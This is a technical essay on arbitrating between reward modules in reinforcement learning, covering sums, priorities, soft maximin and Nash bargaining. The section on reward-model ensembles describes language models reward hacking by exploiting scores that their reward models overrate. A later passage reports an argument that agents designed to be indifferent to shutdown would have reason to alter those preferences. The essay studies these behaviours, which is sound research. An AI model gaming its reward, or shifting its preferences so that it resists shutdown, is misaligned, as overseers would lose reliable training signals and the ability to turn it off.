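An agent that chooses the action with the highest minimum value at each step may not give the worst-off module the best total over time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe an agent that can give one unit of reward to either of two modules. Its best choice may depend on which module has received less so far, so it needs to remember past rewards. Without that memory, it can do well on average by choosing at random. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a way to learn such a random policy by searching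 for the weights that make the best achievable weighted sum as small as possible. In the two-module example, those weights are one half each, and the best weighted sum is 0.5 per step. An agent that tosses a fair coin gives each module that amount on average.

### Multiplying action probabilities

A module can also express its values as a policy that gives each action a probability. The usual formula, softmax, makes the probability of action a proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the best action, and a high one spreads it out. The arbitrator multiplies the modules' probabilities for each action and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. With every temperature at 1, the rabbit's figures are:

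| Probability | Forage | Flee | Shelter | Graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 95.0% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Safety | 0.01% | 87.6% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
| Rest | 3.5% | 1.3% | 69.6% | 25.6% |
| Product, rescaled | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 98.8% |

The Food module gives foraging a probability near 100%, but the Safety module gives it only 0.01%, which is enough to block it. Grazing wins because no module gives it a very low probability.

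This looks like a new kind of rule, but for softmax policies it is the sum rule again, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

exp(Q₁/τ₁) × exp(Q₂/τ₂) × … = exp(Q₁/τ₁ + Q₂/τ₂ + …)

The most probable action is therefore the one with the highest total after dividing each module's values by its temperature. Halving a module's temperature has the same effect as doubling its rewards. Grazing stays the most probable action as long as Safety's temperature is between 1/4 and 7, the reciprocals of the earlier thresholds of 4 and 1/7. A module that is overconfident, perhaps because it has had little training experience, gets the same extra influence as one with inflated rewards.

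If one module gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the product for that action is zero whatever the other modules assign. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a hand-written safety rule can. If every action gets a zero from at least one module, the product is zero for every action and the agent has no policy.

#### "Or" and "and"

Multiplying policies is a way to look for actions that suit two goals at once. In *Will it Blend?*, van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) asked when an agent can solve a new task by combining value functions it has already learned, without further training. Their modules learn soft Q-values, which include a penalty, scaled by τ, for straying from a reference policy such as acting at random.

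For a task of the form "reach goal A or goal B", the combination is exact:

Q(s, a) = τ log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(Qᵢ(s, a)/τ)

The weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The result holds only if the tasks share the same states and actions, each action has a predictable result, rewards are undiscounted, and the tasks differ only in the rewards at the states where an episode ends. The same formula must also combine the tasks' rewards in those states into the new task's rewards. Under these conditions, the exponentials exp(Q/τ) satisfy a linear equation, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution.

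As τ approaches zero, the weights no longer affect the result, and the formula becomes the maximum of the modules' Q-values. Acting on that maximum is the same as the earlier rule of following only the module with the highest Q-value. It is the right rule for an "or" task, where reaching either goal is enough. The rabbit's problem is different because the rabbit has to both eat and stay alive.

For "and" tasks, van Niekerk and colleagues cite a result by Haarnoja and colleagues, who average two modules' soft Q-values. If the combined task's reward is the average of the two modules' rewards, the averaged Q-value is never below the task's true value. It can be too high by an amount that depends on how far the two modules' policies diverge now and later. Egocentric learning produces the same overestimate in a sum.

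The experiments used a video game with six objects, a square and a circle in each of three colours. Combining networks trained separately to collect purple objects and blue objects produced an agent that took the shortest path to any object of either colour. Averaging the networks for "blue" and "square" produced a good but imperfect agent for collecting the blue square. The averaged values had misleading peaks elsewhere, and the agent performed worse near the beige square, which has the right shape but the wrong colour. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee that both conditions are met.

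### Strict priority with slack

A lexicographic rule ranks the modules and uses a lower-ranked one only to choose among actions that tie under the modules above it. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) also allows near-ties. The arbitrator keeps every action whose value for the top module is within some slack of that module's best value. It then filters the remaining actions by the next module in the same way, and so on down the list.

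Suppose Safety comes first, and Food then picks its favourite from whatever Safety accepts:

| Safety's slack | Actions Safety accepts | Food's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | flee | flee |
| 2 | flee, graze | graze |
| 5 | flee, graze, shelter | graze |
| 9 | all four | forage |

With no slack, Safety is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Whenever it assigns one action a higher value than another, however slightly, the agent prefers that action too, and the other modules can only break exact ties. Learned values almost never tie exactly, so Food might never affect the choice, even when the wolf is far away. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a 2025 paper motivated by AI safety, derives such priorities from axioms about rational choice. It describes them as ranking an infinitesimal gain for the first objective above a large gain for the second.

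Slack lets the other modules influence the choice, but it brings back the problem of units. If Safety's rewards were ten times larger, grazing would be 20 below fleeing, and a slack of 2 would no longer allow it. Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the slack as a proportion of the module's best value. The unit then no longer matters, but the zero point does. In the original table, a slack of 25% is 2, so the rabbit grazes. If a constant bonus added 40 to every value in Safety's row, the best value would be 48 and the slack 12, so the rabbit would forage.

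Slack also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Safety's slack is 5 and the rabbit finds a burrow worth 12 to Safety and 0 to Food. Only fleeing and entering the burrow now meet Safety's threshold of 7 (12 minus 5). Fleeing is worth more to Food than the burrow, so the rabbit flees instead of grazing, even though it never enters the burrow. A fixed threshold, such as allowing any action worth at least 3 to Safety, avoids this. But the designer then has to know what level of safety is achievable and specify what the agent should do when no action meets the threshold.

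### What priority costs over time

Under lexicographic Q-learning, a lower module's update takes its maximum only over the next-state actions that the higher modules allow. Food's learned values therefore don't include rewards that Safety's restrictions put out of reach. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy in strict order of priority if the usual conditions for Q-learning hold and the slack is positive but smaller than the smallest gap in value between any two actions, for any module in any state. The designer normally can't know the size of that gap in advance.

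Larger slack can lead to greater losses than one table shows, because the agent can use the slack again at every step. The top module's eventual loss is provably at most the slack divided by 1 − γ. With a slack of 2 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, Safety could lose up to 20 over time, more than twice the gap between fleeing and foraging. The same limit holds for the second module, but the proof doesn't extend to a third. Thresholds are no easier to learn with, because the equation behind Q-learning's guarantee doesn't hold for them, as *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

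In a single state, the sum rule with a very large weight on Safety can choose the same action as a rule that gives Safety strict priority. In the rabbit's state, any multiplier above 4 makes it flee. But Skalse and Abate prove that, except in degenerate cases, no finite weight reproduces the priority rule's whole ordering of policies. Because the agent can mix its actions at random, some pairs of policies differ minutely in safety and much more in food, and for any finite weight the sum will sometimes prefer the policy with more food. They prove the same for maximising the lowest total and for thresholds. This limit doesn't matter if the designer cares only about the final policy, because any given deterministic policy is optimal under some single reward. However, the designer may already have to know the policy to write that reward.

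### Tests of safety-first agents

Skalse and colleagues compared their agents with three methods that maximise reward subject to a limit on harm. The agents had to reach a goal in a large grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten went in a random direction. The value-based agent, which uses the rule described above, was the safest but earned no reward. Two other lexicographic agents, which adjust a policy directly, earned the most reward and were about as safe as the better rival methods. Putting safety first can therefore paralyse an agent, but does not always do so.

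In another test, a car had to cross a busy junction. All the agents collided about as often as one that acted at random, though they got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the lexicographic agents went on to improve their second objective when the first proved too hard. In a real car, that collision rate would be a reason not to use the policy. A priority order only compares the available policies and doesn't ensure that the best of them is safe enough to use.

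*LexiSafe* (2026) supports using priorities rather than weights when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. It trains the agent in phases, first reducing the most important kind of harm, then the next, and only then raising the reward. The agent followed whichever order of harms the designer specified. For a comparison agent trained on a weighted sum, increasing the weight on crashes did not reliably reduce violations or make it as safe as the *LexiSafe* agent. The best weights also varied from task to task.

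### Concave transforms

Strict priority ignores a small loss to Food however large it becomes. A softer approach applies a curve to every Q-value before adding, so that losses count for more than equal gains. This is known as soft maximin, and one such curve is

f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is above 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

It is concave, meaning that its slope falls as x rises. Each further gain adds less than the one before, and each further loss subtracts more. The rabbit's transformed values are:

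| Transformed value | Forage | Flee | Shelter | Graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Safety | −1.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Rest | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Total | 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Foraging tied for last under the plain sum and is now last by a wide margin, because Safety's −1 lies on the steep side of the curve.

Each module's influence now depends on where zero falls on its scale. Subtracting 20 from Rest's row gives sheltering a transformed value of about −1.2 million and grazing about −3.3 million, so Rest controls the choice, as it did under the lowest-value rule. Adding 100 to Safety's row shrinks its transformed gap between grazing and foraging from 3.7 to 0.07, so Safety has almost no effect on the decision. This dependence on zero can be useful if zero marks a real boundary, such as the point at which an animal starts to run short of water, because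 a module in deficit then gains influence automatically. If the position of zero is just an accident of how someone wrote the rewards, the modules' influence is arbitrary too.

Experiments in four small grid worlds compared this curve with a rule that put a threshold on harmful side effects. After training, the two methods did about equally well in three of the worlds. In one of these, where the agent carried bottles along a corridor and sometimes dropped and broke them, the threshold agent made more mistakes during training. In some runs its progress stalled at around 2,000 episodes and recovered only at around 4,000, because random exploration made every route to finishing the task look too risky. The curve did worse in the fourth world, where the agent had to push a box without jamming it into a corner. Over 16 rescalings of the side-effect reward, the curve did better in five and worse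 in two, so it was not clearly more robust to scale.

Flattening gains too much also causes a problem. In a world with food, drink and gold, where gold was worth sixteen times as much per step as food, an agent that used −exp(−x) for both gains and losses spent 40 of its last 5,000 steps on gold. An agent that used the logarithm for gains instead spent about 258. Once the value of gold passed a certain point, the first agent visited gold less often as its value rose further, because the agent already had so much that more gold counted for almost nothing.

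### The lowest score from several reward models

Developers use the lowest-value rule in training language models, where all the modules have the same goal. A reward model is a network that predicts which responses people will prefer. A language model trained for too long on a reward model's scores learns to write responses that the reward model overrates, and real quality falls while the score keeps rising.

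Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from different random starts and gave each response the lowest of their five scores. The lowest score overrates a response only if all five models do. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, and in the more realistic tests they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training data.

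Coste and colleagues first used the scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. Quality never declined under the lowest-score rule, but it did decline when they averaged the scores and there were wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score rule reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably lowered quality. They warn that the lowest score can be too cautious.

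Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging and taking the minimum are two ends of one formula:

effective reward = −β log [ average over i of exp(−rᵢ/β) ]

As β falls from a very large value toward zero, the result moves from the average of the scores toward the minimum. The formula is the "or" formula with its signs reversed, and it ranks responses in the same order as the sum of −exp(−rᵢ/β), a concave transform of each score. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists a similar soft minimum among the ways to combine reward models that judge different qualities.

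Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average, but it can subtract too much. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 8 and the other two score it 2. The average is 6.8 and the variance is 5.76, so subtracting the full variance gives 1.04, lower than any of the ten scores. The soft minimum with the corresponding β of 0.5 gives about 2.8. Hahami and colleagues present this as a mathematical result, not a training result. They also note that when β is small, one very low score can determine the outcome.

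Current results do not show that taking the minimum is clearly best. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preferences and training a new reward model in each. Taking the lowest score across all the rounds' reward models worked much better when those models were larger, and by the fourth round it came close to the best method, which was to train one reward model on all the preference data. The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, so the ranking may differ at larger scales. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

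The main limit is that reward models make the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each score into true quality, errors shared by all the models, and errors specific to one. If five models have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent models would. Shared errors don't show up as disagreement, and Afrin and Shihab prove that they can't be detected from the scores alone. If every model overrates a response by 3, the scores are the same as if the response were 3 better. They study the average, but taking the minimum doesn't remove the shared error either, because adding 3 to every score adds 3 to the lowest. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), adding more reward models fine-tuned from the same base model brings the language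 model closer to their shared bias.

Caution in one training stage can also cause problems in a later one. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data, which kept them closer to their starting point, were more prone to reward hacking when they later learned from new responses.

### False alarms and faulty modules

The lowest-value rule protects against modules that overrate an action, but not against modules that underrate one. If Food mistakenly valued foraging at 50, the sum rule would send the rabbit into the long grass, while the lowest value for foraging would still be Safety's −1. But if Rest mistakenly valued grazing at 2 instead of 5, the lowest-value rule would make the rabbit shelter, while the sum rule would keep it grazing. The lowest-value rule suits reward models because training pushes the language model toward responses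 that they overrate. It doesn't push the language model toward responses they underrate, though the language model may lose some good ones.

Under strict priority, the effect of an error depends on the faulty module's rank. With Safety first, a slack of 2 and Food second, no error in Rest's values changes the rabbit's action in this state. Any underestimate of grazing in Safety's values makes the rabbit flee, because grazing is already exactly 2 below fleeing, the limit the slack allows.

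False alarms become more common as the number of modules grows. If each module wrongly blocks a good action 5% of the time, independently of the others, three modules block it 14% of the time and twenty block it 64% of the time. Lexicographic slack always leaves at least one action, but hard vetoes may leave none, so the designer has to provide a default. That default must be safe in context; standing still, for example, is dangerous for a robot on a railway line. Some rules keep the agent at its default until every module ranks another action higher, which gives each module influence over what replaces the default.

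One remedy is to require two low scores before blocking an action, or to average the lowest few. This makes sense for reward models that all judge the same thing, where a single low score is often noise. It would be dangerous for the rabbit, because Safety may be the only module that detects the wolf, and its low score would always be outnumbered. A designer could instead train several versions of Safety and base the veto on the median of their values. A fault in one version would then do little harm, unless the versions all learned from the same data and made the same mistake.

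## Bargaining between modules

If an agent leaves its default action only when every module would do better, each module has a veto. Several other actions may pass that test, however, and the agent still needs a way to choose between them. Economists call this a bargaining problem. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, solved it for two people, and the same rule works for any number of modules. It starts from the disagreement point, the value dᵢ that each module i would get if the modules failed to agree. Among the actions that leave every module above its disagreement value, the agent takes the one with the largest product of gains:

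choose the action a that maximises Πᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − dᵢ), subject to Qᵢ(s, a) > dᵢ for every module i

The modules don't actually negotiate, since the arbitrator can calculate the answer from their Q-values. (Nash voting, in which separately trained networks spend a budget of votes, is a different procedure.)

### The product of gains

Suppose disagreement means that the rabbit draws a module at random and takes its favourite action. It would then forage, flee or shelter with equal probability, which is worth 5.33 to Food, 3.33 to Safety and 3.67 to Rest. Subtracting these values from the original table gives the gains:

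| Gain over disagreement | Forage | Flee | Shelter | Graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 4.67 | −3.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| Safety | −4.33 | 4.67 | −0.33 | 2.67 |
| Rest | −0.67 | −1.67 | 2.33 | 1.33 |

Only grazing leaves all three modules better off, so the rabbit grazes.

If Safety's rewards were ten times larger, its disagreement value would be 33.3 and its gain from grazing would be 26.7. Every action's product would also be ten times larger, so the ranking would stay the same. A constant bonus raises a module's Q-values and its disagreement value by the same amount, so the module's gains don't change.

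Nash showed that no other rule for two people ignores units in this way while also meeting three further conditions. The rule must never choose an outcome that both people could improve on, it must treat them alike when their positions are symmetrical, and its choice must not change when unchosen outcomes are removed (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Because units don't matter, each person's gains can be rescaled so that the outcome with the largest product gives both people 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a small chance of that outcome, with (1, 1) otherwise, would raise the product above 1. The available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set with the same limit. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from that set, and by the third, it remains the choice when only the available outcomes are left. In *Two-Person Cooperative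 Games* (1950), Nash also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation itself.

Nash's rule satisfies independence and scale invariance without a dictator, which Arrow's theorem seemed to rule out. This is possible because the rule compares two actions using a third value for each module, the disagreement value. The ratios of the differences between these three values are the same whatever unit the module uses.

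A designer can still give some modules more weight than others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as the bargainers and raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence before multiplying the gains together. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence then doesn't change the result, because xᵃ times xᵇ is xᵃ⁺ᵇ.

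Other bargaining rules satisfy different conditions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and the egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* compares bargaining rules on dividing a pie. One party values a share x at x, while the other is averse to risk and values it at √x. Nash's rule gives the risk-averse party one third of the pie, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it 38%. A module whose value rises quickly at first and then levels off is like the risk-averse party, so under Nash's rule it will tend to get less of whatever the modules are competing for.

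### Lotteries over actions

Nash assumed the bargainers could also agree on a lottery, such as a coin toss between two outcomes. Allowing lotteries makes no difference in the rabbit's original state, because no lottery has a larger product of gains than grazing.

This matters a great deal at the clearing, where Food and Rest slightly prefer crossing and Safety stands to lose heavily. If the modules fail to agree, the random draw makes the rabbit cross with probability 2/3. Food and Rest gain only if that probability rises, and Safety gains only if it falls, so no agreement improves on the draw for all three. Using each module's lowest value as its disagreement value doesn't help. If p is the probability of crossing, the product of the modules' gains is then proportional to p²(1 − p), which is again largest at p = 2/3.

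Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the corresponding result for two theories and two options. When each theory's disagreement value is the value it assigns to its worst option, Nash's rule selects each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, regardless of the stakes for either theory. In a choice between two actions, Nash's rule can therefore be as insensitive to the severity of a danger as a vote is.

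### The disagreement point as a source of power

Inflating a module's rewards no longer gives it more influence, but raising its disagreement value does, because the arbitrator must then find an action that is better for that module than the default. Suppose the rabbit flees whenever the modules disagree. Safety already assigns fleeing its highest value, so no agreement can improve on it for Safety, and the rabbit flees. A module therefore controls the agent in any state where the default is the action it values most. A designer can use this on purpose, for example by making "go round" the default at the clearing.

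Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely natural disagreement point for moral theories, which have no real negotiation to break off. The same is true of most modules. Besides the random draw and a fixed default, they consider giving each theory its lowest available value. They also describe a grant-maker who is torn between a form of utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans:

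| Proposal | All animals | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease control | 15 | 9 |
| Cruel experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three proposals, the theories' lowest values are 10 and 0, and disease control wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the rat experiments lowers the first theory's disagreement value from 10 to −50. Cash transfers then win, with 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585 for disease control, even though neither theory would choose the experiments. To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take the lowest values only from options that no other option beats under every theory.

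Setting the disagreement point by random draw allows a different distortion. If the rabbit could raid the wolf's den, which is worth 17 to Food, raiding would become Food's highest-valued action and raise its disagreement value to 7.67. Grazing alone is worth only 7 to Food, so it would no longer be an acceptable bargain. The best lottery would be to graze about 82% of the time and raid the den 18% of the time. Nash's rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives only while the disagreement point stays fixed, and here a gross overestimate in one module's values would be enough to move it.

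The modules can also compete before they bargain. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) does this for a learner with several objectives, and uses the approximate equilibrium of the competition as the disagreement point. This avoids choosing the disagreement point arbitrarily, but an objective that does well in the competition also starts the bargaining from a strong position.

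### One decision or a whole policy

Safety does badly at the clearing because it has nothing to trade. Suppose the rabbit will also come to an empty field, where it can either lie down and eat or keep watch, and that each value below counts only what follows from that one decision:

| Module | Cross | Go round | Eat | Keep watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6 | 0 |
| Safety | −100 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
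| Rest | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4 | 0 |

If the modules bargain separately over each decision, the rabbit crosses the clearing two times in three and eats in the field two times in three. Together, the two decisions are worth 8.97 to Food, −64.67 to Safety and 5.63 to Rest. If the modules bargain once over the whole policy, the rabbit always goes round the clearing and always eats in the field, which is worth 10.9 to Food, 5 to Safety and 6.9 to Rest. Safety accepts eating in the field, where it has little at stake, in exchange for going round the clearing.

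Scott Garrabrant gives a similar case in *Respecting your Local Preferences*. Two parts of a person, one that wants to save the world and one that wants to play video games, have power 2/3 and 1/3. There are five kinds of world, in which effort is one to five times as effective. If the parts bargained separately in each world, the person would work two thirds of the time in every world. If they bargain over all five at once, the person works full time in the three worlds where effort does the most good and plays in the other two. This raises the first part's score from 10 to 12 and the second's from 1.67 to 2. Multiplying the first part's utility by an astronomically large number does not change how the person divides their time.

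Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to Nash's rule because its result depends on the size of the problem. Nobody can bargain over a whole lifetime of decisions at once, and any smaller unit seems arbitrary. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, because an algorithm can sometimes evaluate complete policies. The result still depends on which states the designer expects the agent to meet, and adding a module later would require bargaining over everything again.

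### Weighted sums, products and parliaments

The main argument for adding values instead of multiplying gains is Harsanyi's theorem, which Pitis applied to modules with different discount factors. The theorem requires the agent to be indifferent between two options whenever all its modules are, so the agent's value for an option can depend only on the modules' values for it. Under the standard axioms of rational choice, a fair coin toss between two options is worth the average of their values, both to each module and to the agent. The only formula that meets these conditions for all lotteries is a weighted sum of the modules' values, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't solve the problem of units.

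The product rule breaks these axioms. Suppose one action is worth 1 to the first module and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and both disagreement values are 0. Each action has a product of 0, but tossing a coin between them gives each module 0.5 on average, a product of 0.25. The agent is indifferent between the two actions but prefers the coin toss to either. Once the coin has landed, the agent would prefer to toss it again for the same reason, so it has to commit to the result.

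Garrabrant defends the product as part of what he calls geometric rationality. An ordinary expectation multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. A geometric expectation raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. *The Geometric Expectation* points out that a gambler maximises the geometric expectation under the Kelly rule, a method of choosing how much of one's wealth to stake. Nash bargaining also maximises a geometric expectation, for someone who does not know which of the bargainers they will turn out to be. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* adds that lotteries are crucial to the benefits of geometric rationality, so supporters of the product regard the preference for a coin toss as part of the method.

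On any single problem, if the agent can use lotteries, some weighted sum selects the Nash solution. Each module's weight is 1 divided by its gain from that solution. For the rabbit, the weights are 0.6 for Food, 0.375 for Safety and 0.75 for Rest, and the weighted totals are 7.9 for forage, 5.7 for flee, 8.0 for shelter and 10.2 for graze. With these weights, every module gains exactly 1 from grazing, so grazing also has the highest minimum gain. The two sides disagree about what to do when the options change. Harsanyi's agent keeps its weights, while an agent that bargains afresh recalculates them.

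Greaves and Cotton-Barratt check the product rule against intuition using the example of a donor who is unsure whether to fund poverty relief or animal welfare. Many people in that position want to split the money. The product rule can recommend splitting even when a weighted sum would give everything to one cause, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole amount just as highly. They doubt that people who want to split the money would find the two options equally good. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a sum of normalised values, such as one where each value function is scaled to have the same variance. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question which approach is better.

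Bostrom (2009) sketched a less formal proposal, a parliament of moral theories, as a metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates can trade votes and make deals, and each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Because even a few votes affect the odds, a majority has a reason to offer a small minority a compromise. In their example, a diner has 40% credence in a theory that favours pork pie. Delegates for the theories that hold the other 60% strongly oppose pork, and no delegate strongly objects to lentil curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose curry.

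Without a deal, each of the rabbit's modules would vote for the action it values most, which leads to the random draw used above as the disagreement point. All three do better if they all vote for grazing, but the deal has to be binding because each module would gain by breaking it alone. Food, for example, would get 8 on average instead of 7 if it alone voted for foraging.

Newberry and Ord don't want an unpopular option to win by luck, so they suggest that the delegates negotiate as if the lottery were real, while the option with the most votes wins. That works for imaginary delegates, but networks trained on the outcomes would presumably learn that there was no lottery. Newberry and Ord also accept that voting on each decision separately can produce a sequence of decisions that is worse than some other sequence according to every theory, and that a single vote on everything would be too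 complex to carry out.

### Committees in which every member has a veto

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses a committee to describe how an agent behaves, not to design one. One member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, and the committee exchanges its pizza only if neither objects. It will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, but it won't exchange one topping for the other. Its preferences are incomplete because it neither prefers one topping nor treats the two as interchangeable. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. An agent with such preferences cannot lose money by paying for a series of exchanges that returns it to its starting point.

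The drawback is that the agent can get stuck in its current action. Switching between any two of the rabbit's four actions would make at least one of the three modules worse off, so a rabbit governed by this committee would keep doing whatever it was already doing, such as fleeing.

Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such a committee is. Nate Soares had argued, in a conversation written up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, that the members would do better by making contracts. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument with these values:

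| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David receive random offers to exchange their pizza. John vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

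The same trick works whenever the committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell show that if no such trio is left, a utility function can describe the committee's choices. They conclude that the members have an incentive to keep making contracts until the committee acts as a single utility maximiser. This matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that neither resist nor seek shutdown. If the argument is right, such agents would have a reason to change those preferences.

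Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as informal and list several gaps. The members must expect the same offers, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. They also ignore the future when they accept or refuse an exchange, yet they plan for it when they sign the contract. If they looked ahead when trading too, the value of a pizza would depend on the time left to exchange it, and the contract would have to cover a whole policy.

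Critics reply that an agent can have incomplete preferences without being made up of separate modules. It may lack the information or time to compare two options, in which case it has no modules that could bargain with each other. An agent that looks ahead can also choose a plan to which it prefers no other plan, without ever forming a preference between those two options.

The second reply is correct about preferences, but it affects behaviour less than it may seem to. If the modules can use lotteries, any policy that they could not all improve on maximises some weighted sum of their values. If they bargain once over complete policies and keep to the result, those weights stay fixed, and the agent acts like Harsanyi's. Modules that can renegotiate, or that cannot make binding deals, need not merge in this way. The contract argument does not apply to the rabbit's state taken alone, because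 the modules do not unanimously prefer any of the four actions to another. The utility function that describes them gives all four actions the same value, so it does not help the agent choose.

### Learning to maximise Nash welfare

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually set every disagreement value to zero and maximise the geometric mean of the total rewards, known as Nash welfare. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) places Nash welfare in a family of averages set by one number, p. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, setting it to 0 gives the geometric mean, and the minimum is the limit as p falls towards minus infinity.

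Nash welfare depends on what has already happened. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with n objectives. Chance first gives one of them a reward of 1, and the agent can then give 1 to all but one. An agent that remembers who has been paid leaves out that objective, so all of them finish with 1. An agent without memory can't do better than a Nash welfare of 1/n on average. Their method, Welfare Q-learning, therefore keeps a running total R of each objective's discounted rewards and, at step t, chooses

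the action a that maximises W(R + γᵗ Q(s, a))

Here W is the geometric mean, and R and Q(s, a) each contain one number per objective. Objectives that have received little so far get priority.

Fan and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds. In the first, a taxi served several routes, each with its own reward. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of the rewards neglected some routes whatever the weights, and had the lowest Nash welfare. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. Switching between routes every 227 steps did almost as well, but the researchers had to search for that interval.

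In the second world, the agent collected gold, gems and swords, which appeared and disappeared at random. An agent that switched between goals did worse there because it walked past useful items nearby. The weighted-sum agent tended to neglect swords, but when Fan and colleagues raised the reward for swords to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent collected much the same mixture in both cases, which is good evidence that scale invariance still holds when the values are learned. The comparison of welfare scores is less informative, because the method was built to maximise that score.

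Their method requires total rewards that are never negative, so a module like Safety, which learns mainly from penalties, would first need a new zero point, and choosing one again raises the question of where to put the disagreement point. The learned values converge, but not necessarily to the best policy. Fan and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best average Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, whereas maximising the Nash welfare of the average rewards is tractable. The easier goal allows a policy that gives everything to one objective in each run and is fair only over many runs, like the donor's coin toss.

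Adding objectives also increases the welfare lost during learning. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds on this loss, and both grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Part of that growth comes only from the scale of the measure, because a product of many large returns is very large.

Bargaining can also determine each training update instead of each action. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a GRPO-based version for language models with several rewards. For each reward, the method calculates the change to the network that would improve that reward fastest. It then combines these changes, choosing weights so that each reward's weight multiplied by its expected gain from the combined update is about 1. The weights and gains in the rabbit's bargain have the same relation.

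## Learning which module to listen to

The rules described so far compute an action from the modules' values, so the designer has to decide how one module's values compare with another's. The alternative is to define one global reward for the whole agent and train the arbitrator to maximise it. The modules still learn from their own rewards, while the arbitrator learns by trial and error which module to follow in each state, or how much weight to give each one.

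### A switch between modules

Long-Ji Lin proposed a simple version, hierarchical Q-learning, in 1993. The modules first learn their own tasks. A switch then learns Q(s, i), the total global reward the agent can expect if it obeys module i in state s. When the agent has carried out module i's favourite action, received a global reward of R and arrived in state s′, the switch updates its estimate:

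Q(s, i) ← (1 − α) Q(s, i) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, j) ]

This is ordinary Q-learning with modules in place of actions. Lin was mainly interested in subtasks that combine to complete a larger task, and Humphrys applied the method to the house robot's competing goals.

In the rabbit's state, the switch learns three values, one each for following Food (forage), Safety (flee) and Rest (shelter). Making Safety's rewards ten times larger would not change its proposal or the values the switch learns. But the rabbit can never graze, because no module proposes it.

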